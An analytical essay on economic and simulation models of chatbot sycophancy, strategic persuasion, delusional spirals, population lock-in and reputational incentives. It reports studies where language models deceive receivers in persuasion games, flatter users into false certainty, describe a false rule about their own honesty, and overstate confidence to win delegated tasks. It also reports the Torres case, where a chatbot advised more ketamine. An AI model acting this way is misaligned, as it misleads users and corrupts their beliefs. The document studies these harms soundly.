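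Evidence that the user can check may make up for some of the missing commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender runs tests in private and chooses what to disclose, but the receiver can verify whatever is disclosed. The sender can still do as well as it would with full commitment if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response that the sender never prefers to the outcomes under its best rule. Dropping the plan is such a response. A chatbot that runs a calculation and shows the user its inputs and code is closer to this model than one that writes a confident paragraph. The benefit goes to the system, though. In the plan example, the user is no better off under full commitment than if she had not asked.

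### Two users who lean opposite ways

Even when everyone knows the rule, two users with the same prior may end up with very different beliefs because one user's plan passed and the other's failed. But if all users start with the same correct prior, the rule cannot make them too optimistic on average, or shift the average beliefs of two groups in opposite directions. Their beliefs will be systematically wrong in one direction only if they misread the rule.

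Tailored evidence is a harder case because the system uses a different rule for each camp. Suppose one user gives the flu vaccine a 60% chance of being safe and another gives it 40%. For the first user, the system consults a source that always reassures if the vaccine is safe and reassures half the time if it is dangerous. For the second, it consults a source that always warns if the vaccine is dangerous and warns half the time if it is safe. It reports both sources accurately.

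Informed users know how their source works. Naive users think that theirs is impartial and right 75% of the time whichever state holds, which is in fact each source's average accuracy over the two states. The table gives their average belief that the vaccine is safe:

| | Hopeful user | Doubtful user | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Informed, vaccine safe | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
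| Informed, vaccine dangerous | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5 |
| Naive, vaccine safe | 81.8% | 42.4% | 39.4 |
| Naive, vaccine dangerous | 57.6% | 18.2% | 39.4 |

The same evidence narrows the gap between informed users' beliefs and nearly doubles the gap between naive users' beliefs. Informed users move towards the truth on average in both states, even though the system chose each source to suit the user's leaning. The hopeful naive user barely changes her mind when the vaccine is dangerous, because she gives too much weight to a reassurance she was likely to hear anyway.

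Outcomes vary considerably around these averages. Half the time, the hopeful user hears a reassurance and the doubtful user hears a warning. If they are informed, their confidence that the vaccine is safe moves to 75% and 25%, further apart than it began. The other half of the time, both users hear the same true message, and the informed user whose leaning it contradicts becomes certain of it. Whichever message it is, the doubtful user ends up 25 points more confident that the vaccine is safe than the hopeful user.

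Measuring choices can give a different result from measuring beliefs. Suppose each user gets the shot if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Before the conversation, the hopeful user always gets it and the doubtful one never does. Afterwards, the difference in how often they get it falls from 100 percentage points to 50. The drop is the same for informed and naive users, because every message puts both kinds on the same side of 50%. Researchers who recorded only choices would therefore see the two camps converge, even if the users were naive and their beliefs had moved apart.

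Knowing the rule does not guarantee a smaller gap. If only the hopeful user consulted the system, and the vaccine was safe, the gap between informed users would grow from 20 points to 35, because only she would have learned something.

The rule about averages also depends on whose prior is used to calculate the average. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, gives the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy. In that example, no test helps the politician if the two share a prior. When priors differ, as Kamenica reports, the sender can generally gain from some test. Suppose a user believes her plan has a 30% chance of working and rates the system in proportion to that belief, while the system estimates the chance at 50% from its own information. By the system's estimate, a perfect test would raise her average rating from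 30% to 50%. If the system's estimate is more accurate than hers, that gain comes from correcting her belief.

### Persuading a user and agreeing with her

The system in the plan example steers the user toward one particular outcome, whatever the user thinks. A sycophantic system instead steers toward the user's own view. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) models this with a sycophancy rate λ, which measures how far the model follows the user. A sycophantic response repeats the user's stated view regardless of the model's own information, while an honest response reports that information.

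Suppose the system can tell whether a plan is sound, and that it repeats the user's view with probability λ and otherwise tells the truth. If she speaks up for her plan, whatever her private doubts, a λ of 3/7 produces exactly the best persuasion rule, under which the system endorses every sound plan and 3/7 of unsound ones. Nobody could tell from these conversations whether it was promoting the plan or agreeing with her. If she speaks against her plan, a system that wants her to go ahead still endorses 3/7 of unsound plans, while a sycophantic one endorses none of them and criticises 3/7 of the sound ones. Researchers can therefore distinguish persuasion from sycophancy by keeping the facts fixed and reversing the user's stated opinion.

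The two also differ when the user is already convinced. If she thinks her plan has a 70% chance of being sound, she already approves, so persuasion cannot increase her approval. The sycophantic system with a λ of 3/7 would tell her 17% of the time that the plan is unsound, and lose approval it would have kept by saying nothing. Yet praising a plan that its owner already believes in is a standard case of sycophancy. A model can explain this only if users reward agreement for its own sake, or if they misread endorsements and their approval keeps rising with their confidence.

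### Language models in persuasion games

Experiments that put language models in the sender's role have so far tested persuasion towards a fixed goal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) told models to win support for a given claim. They scored each model by how far it moved another model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a seven-point scale running from strong opposition to strong support. The best sender, DeepSeek-R1, moved it 0.23 points towards support in one round and 1.27 over three. Reinforcement learning raised a small Llama model's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38.

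These gains are hard to reconcile with the receiver that the theory assumes. If a receiver shared the sender's prior, knew the sender's rule and took a stance in proportion to her belief, her average stance could not move. The gains also depended heavily on the receiver. In a single round, DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. The scores therefore reflect how easily the receiving model changes its stance as well as how well the sender argues. They do not measure sycophancy, because the sender's target did not depend on the receiver's views.

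In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing knowledge of the persuader's rule during the conversation. Their persuader says how honest it is, for example by telling a car buyer to assume that it lies about bad cars 80% of the time, and then invites the buyer to update accordingly. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was given the probabilities and payoffs, it succeeded 98% of the time with explicit calculations and 58% of the time with a simple appeal. When it had to work out the set-up, the figures were 87% and 84%, although a version in everyday language reached 96%.

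Part of the effect came from the appearance of calculation. In a separate test on a model briefed on Bayesian persuasion, correct arithmetic persuaded the model 80% of the time, incorrect arithmetic 56%, and numbers that had no bearing on the decision 75%. He and colleagues also found that small models tended to accept whatever the persuader proposed. In blind comparisons, 25 AI researchers preferred the messages based on Bayesian persuasion 63% of the time, but they were not making decisions of their own.

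A system can also describe a rule without being bound by it. In the plan example, it could announce that it endorses 3/7 of unsound plans and then endorse them all. A user who believed the announcement would approve every plan, and she could not detect the lie within one conversation.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, came closer to the original model by writing the sender's rule into the receiver's prompt. They then searched for the prompts that served each side best in three standard games, including the courtroom game with its 30% prior. The resulting strategies were close to the known solutions. In the courtroom game, senders reported guilty defendants truthfully and misdescribed some innocent ones. Because the researchers optimised the senders for convictions, the result shows that language models can carry out such a rule, but not whether they adopt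 one with ordinary users.

Removing the rule from the receiver's prompt had little effect on how often the sender lied. Li and colleagues suggest that when a sender plays repeatedly, its need to protect its reputation can substitute for commitment. They had the same two models play several rounds and gave the receiver a record of earlier rounds. During the search, the sender's strategy began close to honesty, shifted to deception once deception became advantageous, and settled at a low rate of lying after the receiver started to retaliate.

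## Repeated conversation and self-reinforcing belief

The models of cheap talk and persuasion mostly cover a single exchange. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model the feedback loop in a longer conversation, where each of the chatbot's answers affects what the user says next. Their opening example is Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 similar cases.

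### One round, repeated a hundred times

Each round of the model has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion about the vaccine, drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that it is dangerous, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite 30% of the time.
2. The system privately samples two news items, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5.
3. The system makes a claim about one item. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim most raises her belief in the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks an item at random and reports it accurately.
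4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

In the simulations, the vaccine is safe and the user starts out 50% sure that it is. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure that the vaccine was dangerous. They chose these settings arbitrarily but report that others give the same pattern. As a rough guide to real systems, they cite SycEval, which found sycophancy rates of 50–70% across several leading models. But SycEval measures how often models give in to a user's rebuttal, which is not quite the same as π.

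They then tested two remedies, separately and together. One restricts the system to true claims, so it can still choose which item to mention but cannot invent one. The other warns the user, who becomes the informed user described earlier.

| | System may invent claims | System may only select truths |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals rise with π, reaching 50% at π = 1 | Fewer spirals, but they still rise with π |
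| Informed user | Far fewer spirals; above the impartial rate for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and declining from 0.6 | Also far fewer, but above the impartial rate from π = 0.2 |

For naive users, even a sycophancy rate of π = 0.1 produced significantly more spirals than an impartial system did, whether or not the system invented claims. For informed users, very frequent sycophancy is safer than occasional sycophancy because it is easier to notice. Selected truths mislead informed users more often than invented claims do, which Chandra and colleagues suspect is because selection is harder to detect.

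To separate the effects of sycophancy from those of inaccuracy alone, the researchers also simulated a system that invents claims at random, regardless of what the user has said. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one among naive users at every positive rate. Among informed users it caused more at rates of 0.8 and above, because random inventions don't follow the user's opinions and so are harder to detect.

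### Why a false belief sustains itself

Chandra and colleagues report only simulations, but their settings for naive users are simple enough to work out by hand. The calculations below are not in their paper.

Each alarming message multiplies a naive user's odds by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. To reach 99% confidence, she needs odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, she gets there after hearing 12 more alarming messages than reassuring ones.

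An impartial system sends an alarming message 2/5 of the time. The chance that alarming messages ever outnumber the others by one is (2/5)/(3/5), or 2/3, and the chance that the lead ever grows by one more is also 2/3 each time. The user reaches false certainty at a lead of 12, so the probability that she ever reaches it is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even if the conversation continues indefinitely.

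Now suppose the system is sometimes sycophantic and she is already almost sure that the vaccine is dangerous. She says so in nearly every round, so the chance that the next message is alarming is

π + (1 − π) × 2/5

Her false belief tends to grow when this chance exceeds 1/2, which happens once π is above 1/6. If the system may only select truths, it can support her false belief only when at least one of the two items is alarming, which happens 64% of the time. The chance is then 0.64π + 0.4(1 − π), and the threshold for π rises to 5/12. The true belief sustains itself at any π because the evidence and the sycophancy both favor it.

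Above the threshold there are thus two self-sustaining beliefs, with a tipping point between them. The table gives the confidence in the false belief beyond which it tends to grow, and the chance that a naive user starting at 50% ever reaches false certainty:

| π | Tipping point, inventions allowed | Chance of false certainty | Tipping point, truths only | Chance of false certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
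| 0 | none | 0.8% | none | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% | none | 2% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% | 92% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 44% | 76% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 71% | 15% |

These figures are for conversations of unlimited length, so a simulation of 100 rounds should give slightly lower rates, especially when π is small. They agree well with a 50-round replication in Konigsberg's draft *The Sycophancy Externality* (2026), which finds rates of 44.5% at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

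At π = 0.5, two alarming messages in a row at the start raise the user's false confidence to 69%, past the tipping point. Restricting the system to truths makes spirals rarer and less durable. At π = 0.5, a user who has reached 99% false confidence has about one chance in 2,500 of ever returning to even odds if the system can invent claims, compared with about one chance in two if it can only tell truths.

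Chandra and colleagues explain the 50% rate at π = 1 by saying that the user's first expressed opinion decides which view she ends up believing. That opinion does matter, but she ends up believing it only about 74% of the time. The system's first answer leaves her 60% sure of it, so she expresses the other view in 40% of second rounds, and the system then agrees with that view.

### From one user to two camps

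The simulated beliefs spread out because each conversation ends near one of the two self-sustaining beliefs. This spread is not yet polarisation, since every simulated user starts at 50%, but the same model can show whether a gap between users who start with opposing beliefs would grow.

Suppose one naive user starts out 60% sure that the vaccine is safe and another 40% sure, a gap of 20 percentage points. After a long conversation, nearly everyone is close to certain one way or the other, so the average belief in each camp is about the share who have settled on the truth:

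| System | Settle on the truth from 60% | Settle on the truth from 40% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | nearly all | nearly all | about 0 |
| π = 0.5, inventions allowed | 82.5% | 52.5% | 30 |
| π = 1, inventions allowed | 74% | 26% | 48 |
| π = 1, truths only | 93% | 73% | 20 |

A system that may invent claims polarises the two camps. A system that is always sycophantic but only chooses which true claims to present leaves the gap between them about the same. It still does harm, because an impartial system would have closed the gap. A study that only compared the camps before and after the conversations would miss this harm, because the gap would have barely changed.

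### How ideal the Bayesians are

The naive user is ideal only in that she calculates her updates correctly, although the paper's title refers to spirals "even in ideal Bayesians". Her 50% rate of false certainty comes from her false model of the system, which leads her to treat her own opinion, repeated back to her, as new evidence about the vaccine. Participants in the rule-discovery experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* may make a similar mistake.

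A partly correct model may not help her. Suppose the system is always sycophantic, but the user assumes a fixed sycophancy rate of 20%. Each agreeing message now multiplies her odds by 1.31 instead of 1.5, so she needs a lead of 18 messages instead of 12. She still hears only agreement and ends up certain of the falsehood half the time. The informed user avoids this because she keeps revising her estimate of π.

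How much safer she is follows from a general property of correct updating. Imagine 200,000 conversations, half with a safe vaccine and half with a dangerous one, in which the system's sycophancy rates are spread just as the informed user expects. Stop each conversation if she becomes 99% sure that the vaccine is dangerous. Because her model of these conversations is right, she is right in at least 99% of the ones that stop. At most 100,000 of those can involve a dangerous vaccine, so at most 100,000/99, or about 1,010, can involve a safe one. There are 100,000 conversations with a safe vaccine, and therefore

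chance of false 99% confidence ≤ 1/99, or about 1%

The bound holds for a conversation of any length and for any rule the system might follow, provided the user knows everything about the rule except π. It applies to the chance averaged over her prior for π, so the chance can exceed the bound at some values of π if it is lower at others.

The published results are consistent with this. According to PPC Land's *always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users mit model finds*, an article in the advertising trade press, the vertical axis of the paper's chart runs to 1.5% for informed users and to 60% for naive ones. The rate for informed users could peak somewhat above 1% at moderate values of π, because it falls again when π is high. In Konigsberg's replication, fewer than 0.2% of informed users were deluded after 50 rounds at any π.

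The bound leaves a much narrower claim than the title suggests. At some rates of sycophancy, a user who reasons correctly reaches false certainty more often than she would with an impartial system, an effect Chandra and colleagues liken to Bayesian persuasion. But averaged over the rates she considers possible, her risk is at most about 1%, close to the 0.8% that a naive user faces with an impartial system. The greater harm to her is that she may not learn the truth. When π is high, she works out that the answers are worthless and stays near 50%, although the vaccine is safe.

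A 1% risk is not negligible for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and Chandra and colleagues make this point about even smaller increases. The bound is also looser for less extreme beliefs. At a 90% threshold it is 1/9, so up to about 11% of informed users could at some point become 90% sure of the falsehood.

Chandra and colleagues also treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how robust real people can be, but a user who updates less correctly can be better at resisting spirals. Someone who ignores the chatbot never spirals, though she also learns nothing from it. A naive user who updates too little, multiplying her odds by 1.2 when the impartial model calls for 1.5, has a 24% chance of false certainty at π = 0.5, compared with 31% for a naive user who multiplies by the full 1.5. Smaller updates make it less likely that a few early messages carry her past the tipping point.

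Real users who have been warned may also do worse than the informed user, who knows both of the system's strategies exactly and how reliable the news is. Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, both suspected their chatbots of sycophancy and kept spiralling. Other studies that Chandra and colleagues cite found that some people who notice sycophancy become sceptical, while others regard it as valid or even welcome. The bound does not cover someone who knows that the system flatters her and believes it anyway.

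### A fixed rule and a user with nowhere else to go

The model describes how beliefs change, and its outcome is not an equilibrium, because neither party acts strategically. The system receives no approval and follows the same rule however the user reacts. The user simply draws an opinion from her belief. The results therefore show what happens if a system behaves this way, but not whether training on approval would keep it behaving this way once users had learned to discount what it says.

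A naive user's chance of false certainty depends on how she chooses which view to voice. At π = 0.5, it would rise from 31% to 38% if she always voiced the view she found more likely. If she voiced each view equally often, whatever she believed, it would fall to 9%. This breaks the loop as effectively as having the system invent claims at random, without responding to her opinion.

The same idea provides a test for sycophancy. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) suggests starting several separate conversations from near-neutral positions that lean slightly in different directions, and checking whether the system supplies conflicting evidence. Suppose a user in the model of Chandra and colleagues argues for ten rounds that the vaccine is dangerous and then, in a fresh conversation, argues for ten rounds that it is safe. An impartial system would agree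 all 20 times with probability (0.4 × 0.6)¹⁰, less than one in a million, whichever view is correct. If she held only one of these conversations, ten agreements could also mean that she is right.

The simulated user also has no other source of information. Suppose that for every message from the system, a naive user also sees m news items that nobody has chosen to suit her, each as reliable as the system's own. Near false certainty, the false belief now sustains itself only if

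π > (1 + m)/6 when the system may invent claims

π > 5(1 + m)/12 when it may only select truths

One outside item per message doubles the thresholds, to 1/3 and 5/6. Two items per message make a false belief unsustainable if the system is limited to true claims, and five do so even if it can make up any claim. Restricting the system to true claims therefore helps a user who also reads the news much more than one who talks only to the chatbot, as Torres increasingly did after he cut himself off from his family.

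This assumes that she takes the outside evidence at face value. In chat logs from users with delusions, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. An item that the system has explained away counts for less than a full item in m. If the system persuades her that the item is part of a cover-up, she may even treat it as evidence against the truth.

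Ghosh and colleagues treat outside evidence in a different way. They describe the user's belief by its log-odds, H, which is positive when she favours the delusion, and suppose that it changes continuously. When she is equally inclined to either view, their equation amounts to

rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh(H) − E

The first term represents the sycophantic loop. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the system echoes the user and how much she likes being flattered. The second term represents her tendency to return to doubt, which grows steeply as she becomes more certain. E is the strength of genuine evidence against the delusion.

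With no evidence, she returns to even odds if a is below 2r. Above that, even odds are unstable and she settles on one of two opposite beliefs. If r is 0.5 and a is 2, for example, she settles at 90% confidence in one view or the other. In Chandra and colleagues' model, she would instead become ever more certain, because nothing in that model pulls her back towards doubt.

Evidence changes her belief lastingly only if it is strong enough to remove the false resting point. With r at 0.5, the equation gives a minimum E of 0.33 when a is 1.5, 0.90 when a is 2 and 2.46 when a is 3. Weaker evidence lowers her confidence a little, but she drifts back when it stops. Evidence above the minimum can move her to the true belief, which then sustains itself. A user in a strong loop may therefore gain more from one overwhelming demonstration than from a steady supply of mild doubts, whereas in the model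 of Chandra and colleagues a steady supply is enough.

In Ghosh and colleagues' model, the chatbot retrieves the user's evidence from the internet. If the chatbot picks sources that fit her current belief, the evidence term becomes part of the loop and strengthens it. Ghosh and colleagues chose the constants in their equation for illustration rather than estimating them from conversations. They also assume that the informed user has no taste for flattery, which sets a to zero and makes her immune by definition.

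There is some direct evidence that the loop exists. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to the messages of users with delusions and found that a model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted significantly better than one in which the chatbot did not influence the user.

The simulated user also cannot leave the conversation. Letting her stop once she feels sure would not protect her. Suppose a naive user stops when she is about 92% sure of either view, which takes a lead of six messages. At π = 0.5 she ends up believing the false view 32% of the time, compared with 8% with an impartial system. She never reaches 99%, so she has not spiralled by the paper's definition, but she may still cancel her vaccination.

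### The people she talks to next

Friends and relatives can supply the outside evidence that the model omits, but a user's beliefs also affect theirs. Konigsberg adds a second stage in which the user, after 50 rounds with the chatbot, talks to a listener for ten rounds. In each round, the user reports an item that she generates from her own belief. If her belief is at 50%, half of her reports are alarming. The listener treats every report as a fresh, honest observation. Konigsberg measures "contagion" as how much lower the listener's average belief in the truth is than it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot.

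| System | Shortfall after a naive user | Shortfall after an informed user |
|---|---|---|
| π = 0.8, inventions allowed | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| π = 1, inventions allowed | 11.4 points | 9.8 points |
| π = 1, truths only | 1.6 points | not detectable |

Konigsberg concludes that a user's vigilance protects her but leaves her friends almost as exposed as before. He argues that listeners can discount someone who is plainly deluded, but an informed user passes on a subtle bias through beliefs that sound moderate.

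The simulation does not support that explanation, because its listener never discounts anyone. The measure also does not distinguish spreading a falsehood from failing to spread the truth. When π is 1 and inventions are allowed, the chatbot's messages have no connection with the vaccine. The beliefs of both naive and informed users then average 50%, and so do their listeners'. The whole shortfall is what listeners would have learned from someone with a better source. But half of the naive users are passing on a falsehood they are sure of, while the informed users have mostly learned nothing. An informed user who could say "I don't know" would do her friend no harm beyond that missed chance to learn.

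The draft identifies a real problem in its listener, who treats a relayed belief as new evidence. The error grows if her resulting belief is passed back to the system.

### Lock-in across a population

Developers train new versions of an AI system on data from people who have already talked to older versions. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop can lock a whole population into a false belief. In their model, N − 1 users and one AI system try to estimate a number. Users repeatedly take noisy measurements of it and tell the system what they currently believe. The system combines their beliefs and reports the result, which users take into account when updating their own beliefs.

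Each user assumes that the system's report is independent of her own view, although her view went into it, so she counts her own evidence twice. The system then learns from her inflated confidence and reports it to all users, who count it again.

Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the system's, where 1 means as much as one's own. A piece of evidence that goes from a user to the system and back reaches N − 1 people, so each round trip multiplies its total weight by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that users settle on the truth if

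(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

and that they almost surely never do if the product is larger.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81. Each measurement's echoes die away, leaving it with about five times its proper weight across the population. Users are overconfident, but new measurements keep correcting their beliefs. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21 and the echoes grow. The echoes of the earliest measurements have had the longest time to grow, so they outweigh everything that comes later, and users' confidence in whatever those measurements happened to show rises without limit.

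Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, since with 100 users it requires weights of only a little over 0.1. It is weak because their system adds up its users' confidence as though each user were a separate source. If the system averaged their beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and lock-in would require λ₂ > 1, meaning that each user would have to trust the system more than herself. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

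The theorem also doesn't establish how far the final belief is from the truth. With 100 users, independent errors and a product of 1.1, the settled estimate typically misses the truth by only about a fiftieth of the error in a single measurement, because there are thousands of early measurements. The population would be far too confident in a value that was almost right. Lock-in does serious damage when the early errors are shared, for example when most people start with the same misconception, because later evidence can no longer correct them.

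To see how the loop might work with opinions in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, take positions from an online debating forum. In each round, an "authority", played by the same model, summarised everyone's views, and the copies then revised their own. On all four topics, opinions started spread out and converged near one end of the scale. The researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and introduced no new evidence during the simulation, so the results show how a group can reach agreement through conversation alone more than how it would resist contrary evidence.

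Qiu and colleagues also looked for traces of the loop in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. If retraining feeds users' ideas back to them, the variety of ideas in their messages should start falling faster when a new version arrives. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, this happened at all three version changes they could examine. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The variety of topics people raise is also an indirect measure of what they believe.

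Delusional spirals increase disagreement between users, whereas lock-in reduces it. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, each user has her own feedback loop with the system, and chance events early on send users to opposite extremes. In the lock-in model all users share one system, so their beliefs converge and polarisation falls, even if they all end up wrong. A system that remembers each user and adapts to her would move users from a shared loop towards separate ones. Qiu and colleagues say that personalisation only shrinks the echo chamber, from one for everybody to one for each user. With a single user the condition for lock-in becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one of them, the user or the system, must give the other's view more weight than its own.

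## Reputation and competition between advisers

The simulations of spirals and lock-in don't model how a user might respond to a record of a system's past answers. If she finds out that the system flattered her and stops using it, the provider loses her later approval. A provider that cares enough about that approval may prefer to be honest.

Suppose flattery gains the provider g today. With probability q the user detects it, and the provider then loses v in every later period. The provider values a payoff one period away at d times the same payoff today, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Losing v in every later period therefore costs v(d + d² + …), or vd/(1 − d), and honesty pays when

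qvd/(1 − d) ≥ g

The condition is the same whether the provider is thinking of flattering her once or in every period until she notices. With g = 1 and v = 2, it gives these thresholds:

| Chance that she detects flattery | Lowest d at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.83 (5/6) |
| 1% | 0.98 |
| 0 | none |

A user is likely to notice when a chatbot misdescribes a television, but much less likely to notice when it wrongly tells her that she need not apologise. If nobody checks a claim, the probability of detection, q, is zero, and reputation cannot keep the provider honest, however patient it is.

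The user also has to tell flattery from honest mistakes. If she wrongly abandons an honest provider 5% of the time and detects flattery 10% of the time, the threshold for d rises from 0.83 to 0.95. If she abandons honest and flattering providers equally often, flattery is always more profitable. If she notices the flattery but stays because she likes it, v is zero.

Reputation can also make a dishonest adviser honest for a while. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a listener who does not know whether her adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth at first to build credibility, then lie once the stakes are high enough. Suppose an enemy could gain 1 by misleading her today, or 5 by misleading her tomorrow on a bigger question if she still trusts it. With d = 0.8, waiting is worth 4, so it tells the truth today. She benefits from today's answer but learns little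 about whether tomorrow's will be true, because a friend would have given the same answer today. Similarly, a system's record on questions where flattery gains little is weak evidence of how it will answer questions where flattery gains a lot.

### When a failure looks like bad luck

The chance of detection depends partly on what the user expects. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to attempt it. Only the agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and it reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it reports honestly or just tries to earn fees. She learns whether the agent can do the task only if she delegates it.

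The researchers prove that, over two rounds of this game, a fee-seeking agent never reports honestly in equilibrium. If the user expected honest reports, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent would then lose no trust by bluffing about a hard task, so it would bluff. In the condition above, her belief that the agent is honest reduces q to zero.

An agent whose reputation would survive a failure claims high confidence on every task, however much it values the future. If one failure would lose it the user's trust, the agent has to weigh today's fee against tomorrow's. Suppose it succeeds at 15% of hard tasks. Bluffing, which means claiming high confidence on a hard task, then earns today's fee for certain but loses tomorrow's with probability 85%. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task if it puts more than about 46% of the total weight on today's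 fee.

A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. It cannot stop bluffing entirely, because the user would then attribute failures to bad luck again. A good reputation gives the agent something to lose, but the agent also bluffs more often as the user's trust grows, because a trusting user is more willing to excuse a failure.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and gave it the true chance of success on each task. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. In the cases where the theory predicts that the agent always claims high confidence, the model did so on 72% of hard tasks. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a confident report, when she was certain to do so. It also underestimated how safe its reputation was. A model that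 understood its users better might therefore claim high confidence on hard tasks more often.

The researchers also gave the model real multiple-choice maths questions and let it judge its own chances of answering correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. Its confidence was also a poorer guide to which answers were right in the game, where the difference in average confidence between correct and incorrect answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139.

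Arghal and colleagues estimate that, with the reporting they measured in the first experiment, a naive user would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to honest agents. A user who knew exactly how the agent reported could recover only 29% of that loss. She could not recover the rest because the reports no longer contain the necessary information, much as a sceptical receiver in the cheap-talk model can correct for the sender's bias but cannot recover the detail the sender left out.

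Overstated confidence differs from sycophancy because it does not depend on the user's opinion. The experiment tested one model in a game that gave it an incentive to win delegations. The results show how that model behaves under that incentive, but not whether training on approval creates such an incentive.

### Advisers who want to look well informed

Some advisers care more about seeming knowledgeable than about seeming honest, which can lead them to agree with a user even if the user doesn't value agreement. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) considered managers who judge workers' reports against their own impressions. A worker who can guess the manager's impression gains by repeating it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational Cheap Talk*, showed that the same incentive to shift reports towards the listener's prior generally rules out fully truthful reports.

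Suppose a user thinks her business plan is probably sound. Her adviser is equally likely to be a good one, whose evidence is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, whose evidence is right 60% of the time, and it does not know which it is. Its evidence says that the plan is unsound. If she takes its report at face value, the adviser can expect her to give these chances, on average, to its being a good one:

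| Her prior that the plan is sound | Does she learn how the plan turns out? | Adviser says "unsound" | Adviser says "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| 70% | No | 42.5% | 55% |
| 80% | Yes | 37% | 43% |
| 80% | No | 37% | 57% |

If her prior that the plan is sound is 80%, the adviser does better to say "sound" even when its evidence points the other way and she will learn the outcome. Its evidence is right 75% of the time on average, which is not enough to outweigh her prior, so the adviser itself still thinks the plan is probably sound. If her prior is 70%, the adviser is honest when she will learn the outcome and panders when she won't. Once she realises that it would say "sound" whatever its evidence, she learns nothing from its answer.

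Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) applied this reasoning to news organisations in *Media Bias and Reputation*. Outlets that want a reputation for accuracy slant their reports towards what their audience already believes, and slant them more when the audience has few other sources. Audiences with different priors then hear different news, which can polarise them. In the example, the adviser might agree both with a user who gives her plan an 80% chance of being sound and with another who gives the same plan 20%. If both users naively treat its report as 75% reliable, their beliefs move to 92% and 8%, and the gap grows from 60 points to 85. If both understand the adviser's incentive, they ignore its report and the gap stays at 60.

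### Two chatbots and one judge

Competition between advisers can remove the incentive to pander. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a human judge who compares answers from two chatbots, as raters do when they produce training data. The correct answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One chatbot knows the answer and the other knows nothing about it. The chatbots know which of them is informed, but the judge does not. She has her own rough estimate, which in the example below can be wrong by up to 0.3 in either direction. Both chatbots answer at the same time, and she picks one. She wants to pick the informed chatbot, and each chatbot wants to be picked.

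The judge can rule out any answer more than 0.3 from her estimate. A true answer always passes this test. In the equilibrium that is best for her, the informed chatbot tells the truth, and the uninformed one gives an answer drawn at random from the distribution of true answers. If only one answer passes, she knows which chatbot is informed. If both pass, each chatbot is equally likely to be the informed one, because their answers have the same distribution. How she breaks the tie therefore doesn't affect how often she is wrong.

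Her way of breaking ties determines what the uninformed chatbot will say. An answer near the middle of the scale can pass when the truth lies a little above or below it. An answer of 1 can pass only when the truth lies below it, so it passes half as often:

| Uninformed chatbot's answer | Chance that it passes | Chance that she picks it if she breaks ties at random | Chance that she picks it if she favours extreme answers |
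|---|---|---|---|
| Between −0.4 and 0.4 | 30% | 15% | 13.5% |
| 0.7 | 26% | 13% | 13.5% |
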